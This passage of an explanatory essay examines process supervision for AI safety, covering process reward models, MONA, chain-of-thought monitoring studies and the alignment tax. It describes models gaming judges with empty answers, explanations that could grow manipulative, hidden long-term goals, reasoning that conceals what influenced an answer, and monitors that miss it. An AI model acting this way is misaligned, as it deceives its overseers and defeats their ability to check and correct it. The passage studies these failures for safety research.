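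In mathematics, this leak does little harm. A solution to the odd-numbers problem can't change the stored answer, so labels based on results may approve a bad step but don't reward tampering. The condition matters much more for agents that send emails or edit files, but methods for agents often use results too. For example, the decision model that scored household tasks was given the outcome of each run. Farquhar and colleagues think that today's systems probably don't need MONA and recommend improving monitoring first. They developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

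### Impressing the judge

A policy can still fool a judge that ignores results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence future rewards, but the policy can still earn more reward by making its current step look better than it is. The empty solutions that earned high PRM scores, such as "Thank you.", needed only one step, so MONA wouldn't have prevented them.

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, expects a model trained this way to write longer and longer explanations of its proposals, which would gradually become manipulative, and false wherever the human auditors can't check them. Holden Karnofsky, whose version of the proposal Byrnes discusses, replies that overselling the next step isn't the kind of behaviour that leads to an AI catastrophe. Byrnes largely accepts this, since fooling an auditor into giving a high score is much less bad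 than manipulating one into helping the model escape.

He is more worried about goals that nobody meant to train. A model that predicts its auditors' verdicts needs expectations about the future, because the auditors have them too. It may develop its own goals for the future, and training won't correct this as long as those goals also help it to please the auditors. The goals could first conflict with pleasing them in a situation where the model can do serious damage. MONA doesn't prevent this, because it removes a reward for long-term plans but not the ability or desire to make them. Farquhar and colleagues also say that it doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

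### Whether the written steps explain the answer

People who approve a step can follow its text, but the text may not show what produced the answer, as Uesato and colleagues warned. Most of a language model's reasoning may happen in its internal activations, unless developers have built the system from strictly separate modules. Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind modules small enough for people to understand the role of each. A PRM that reads the chain of thought of one very large model doesn't divide that model into such modules.

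In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) measured how often a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its choice. They tested seven reasoning models on everyday choices between two options, ratings, hard multiple-choice questions and coding. They added an irrelevant detail that changed the models' behaviour, such as a passing remark that an airline had faced criticism over its labour practices. In a second version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so.

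A monitor based on GPT-5 read the reasoning and judged whether the detail had influenced the answer. It was told which detail to look for, which made detection easier than it would be in practice. When users had asked for concealment, the monitor caught 60% to 94% of the changed answers, because the models' reasoning tended to mention the instruction. When the detail was only an aside, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four tasks and 11 points lower in a third, but it stayed high in the coding task.

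On the everyday choices, the monitor detected only 16% of the changes caused by an aside. The researchers then told the model, as a well-meaning developer might, to focus on practical factors such as price and timing. The asides still changed the answers, but the monitor's detection rate fell to as low as 5%.

These results matter for step labels because every visible step can be sound. A model might write that airline B costs slightly more but leaves at a better time, which is true and relevant. An annotator would approve it, although the model would have chosen airline A without the remark about labour practices. (For the three Claude models, the monitor saw only summaries of the reasoning, so it may have missed influences that the full text mentioned.)

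*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning an influence on the answer. It examines a common test in which the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and a model may switch to that answer without mentioning the professor. The paper adds that a mention proves little, since a model might bring up the professor only in a final check. Its experiments used small and medium-sized models. This is a fair objection to calling every unmentioned influence unfaithful, but it doesn't help a monitor that has to find the influence in the text.

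Another response is that written reasoning should be more revealing when the model can't do the task without it. To test this, Duzan and Cooper Stickland replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts that a model has to connect before they can affect its choice. The airline flies under another company's licence, that company hires a contractor, and the contractor withheld overtime pay. Detection on the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%, so about half of the changes still went undetected. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports a stronger counterexample. On a difficult medical diagnosis task that required written reasoning, the patient's sex strongly influenced the answers, but the models almost never mentioned that influence.

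None of this affects whether a mathematical proof is valid, because a reader can check each line without knowing how the model found it. But a valid proof doesn't show what the model's goals are or how it will behave on another task, and safety depends on those things too.

### Training on the chain of thought

Rewarding how reasoning looks can make it less informative, because a model may learn to hide an intention rather than abandon it. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that it therefore aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure directly" on chains of thought. That aim is hard to reconcile with the advice in its researchers' 2023 paper, since using a PRM to train a policy on its reasoning steps applies that kind of pressure.

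Anthropic has applied such pressure by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a 2026 post by the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that this happened in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second such incident. Redwood Research adds that preventing these accidents wasn't a top priority because Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on readable reasoning.

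*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) also documents developers' reports that reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is more challenging to monitor than its earlier models, though it still finds the reasoning legible and informative. These changes needn't come from training on the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman cite media reports that Astra's architecture lets it do more reasoning internally, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this.

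Defenders of PRMs can reply that marking a false equation as wrong differs from punishing a model for admitting a bad intention. A judge that checks only validity creates no incentive for a model to hide its plans, as long as it doesn't also mark honest admissions as wrong. PRM800K's instructions make this distinction less clear, because a negative label covers "unreasonable" steps as well as incorrect ones. A developer could also score only the finished solution and not the rough work before it. The rough work might then stay informative, but the approved steps would no longer include the reasoning that monitors most need to see.

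### What the negative alignment tax measured

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues found a negative tax, because their process reward model picked correct answers more often than their outcome reward model. They hoped this would encourage developers to adopt process supervision, though they cautioned that the result might not extend beyond mathematics.

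They didn't train the policy on the scores, so they measured the tax on choosing among finished solutions. Their results on new exams also depend on what one compares the PRM with:

| Exam | Problems | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

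The outcome reward model (ORM) did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams. The process reward model (PRM) solved about ten more problems than the vote out of 150 on those exams, and about 17 more out of 84 on the AMC contests. The PRM did best on every exam, but its lead over the ORM is partly due to the ORM being weak.

Uesato and colleagues did train policies, starting from one that imitated human-written solutions:

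| Further training | Final-answer error, one solution | Final-answer error, best of 96 | Trace error, best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On right final answers | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| On the ORM's choices | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| On the PRM's choices | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When a reward model chose the final solution, the policy trained on the PRM's choices did almost as well as the one trained on the ORM's. With a single solution, the PRM-trained policy's error rate was 3.2 percentage points higher than the ORM-trained policy's, though slightly lower than that of the policy trained on right answers. Its reasoning showed no sign of being sounder either, since the differences in trace error were well within the noise. This PRM was trained on few labels, so a better one might have helped more. On this evidence, using a PRM instead of an ORM in grade-school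 mathematics lowers accuracy slightly or not at all, but does not raise it.

### Sound steps that people would reject

The loss in performance could become much larger when models find good steps that people don't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder but later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say a policy trained with MONA would have found the move very hard to learn, because no human judge would have approved it in advance. Human graders have the same trouble with proofs. On *IMProofBench*, graders doing a second check rejected solutions for citing theorems unfamiliar to them.

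In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good one. In most other work, a baffling step that leads to a high score could be brilliant or could exploit a flaw in the measure, and an overseer may be unable to tell which. Using MONA means losing the brilliant steps in order to avoid the exploits. When the measure is flawed, the work can even be better when the measured reward is lower, as the programming experiment showed.

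People can also take time to evaluate a step they don't immediately understand. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that judges could use prediction markets or whole research projects to evaluate a proposal, and that the model could explain its reasons. The explanations would let people approve more good steps, but would also give the model more chances to mislead them. Approval doesn't have to be perfect either, since in a simple grid world a policy could still do well without reward hacking when the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval scores, provided training also took the next few steps into account.

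Byrnes thinks the tax may be zero or negative today but will become very high for much more capable systems. He imagines a worker who believes the world will end as soon as they press "send", and that their boss will then judge the email without anyone having received it. Such a worker would care only about how the email looked, not whether the project succeeded. Many good decisions also depend on months of earlier work, so an auditor might have to redo much of the project to see why the next step makes sense.

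Stuhlmüller and Byun expected commercial pressure to work against supervising the process, because a developer can almost always improve a single measure by training the whole system on it. Developers have since trained reasoning models largely in that way, by rewarding checked final answers. Stuhlmüller and Byun also predicted that if early advanced systems cause trouble, people will switch to supervising the process for the most important uses, but only if someone has already worked out how to do it well.
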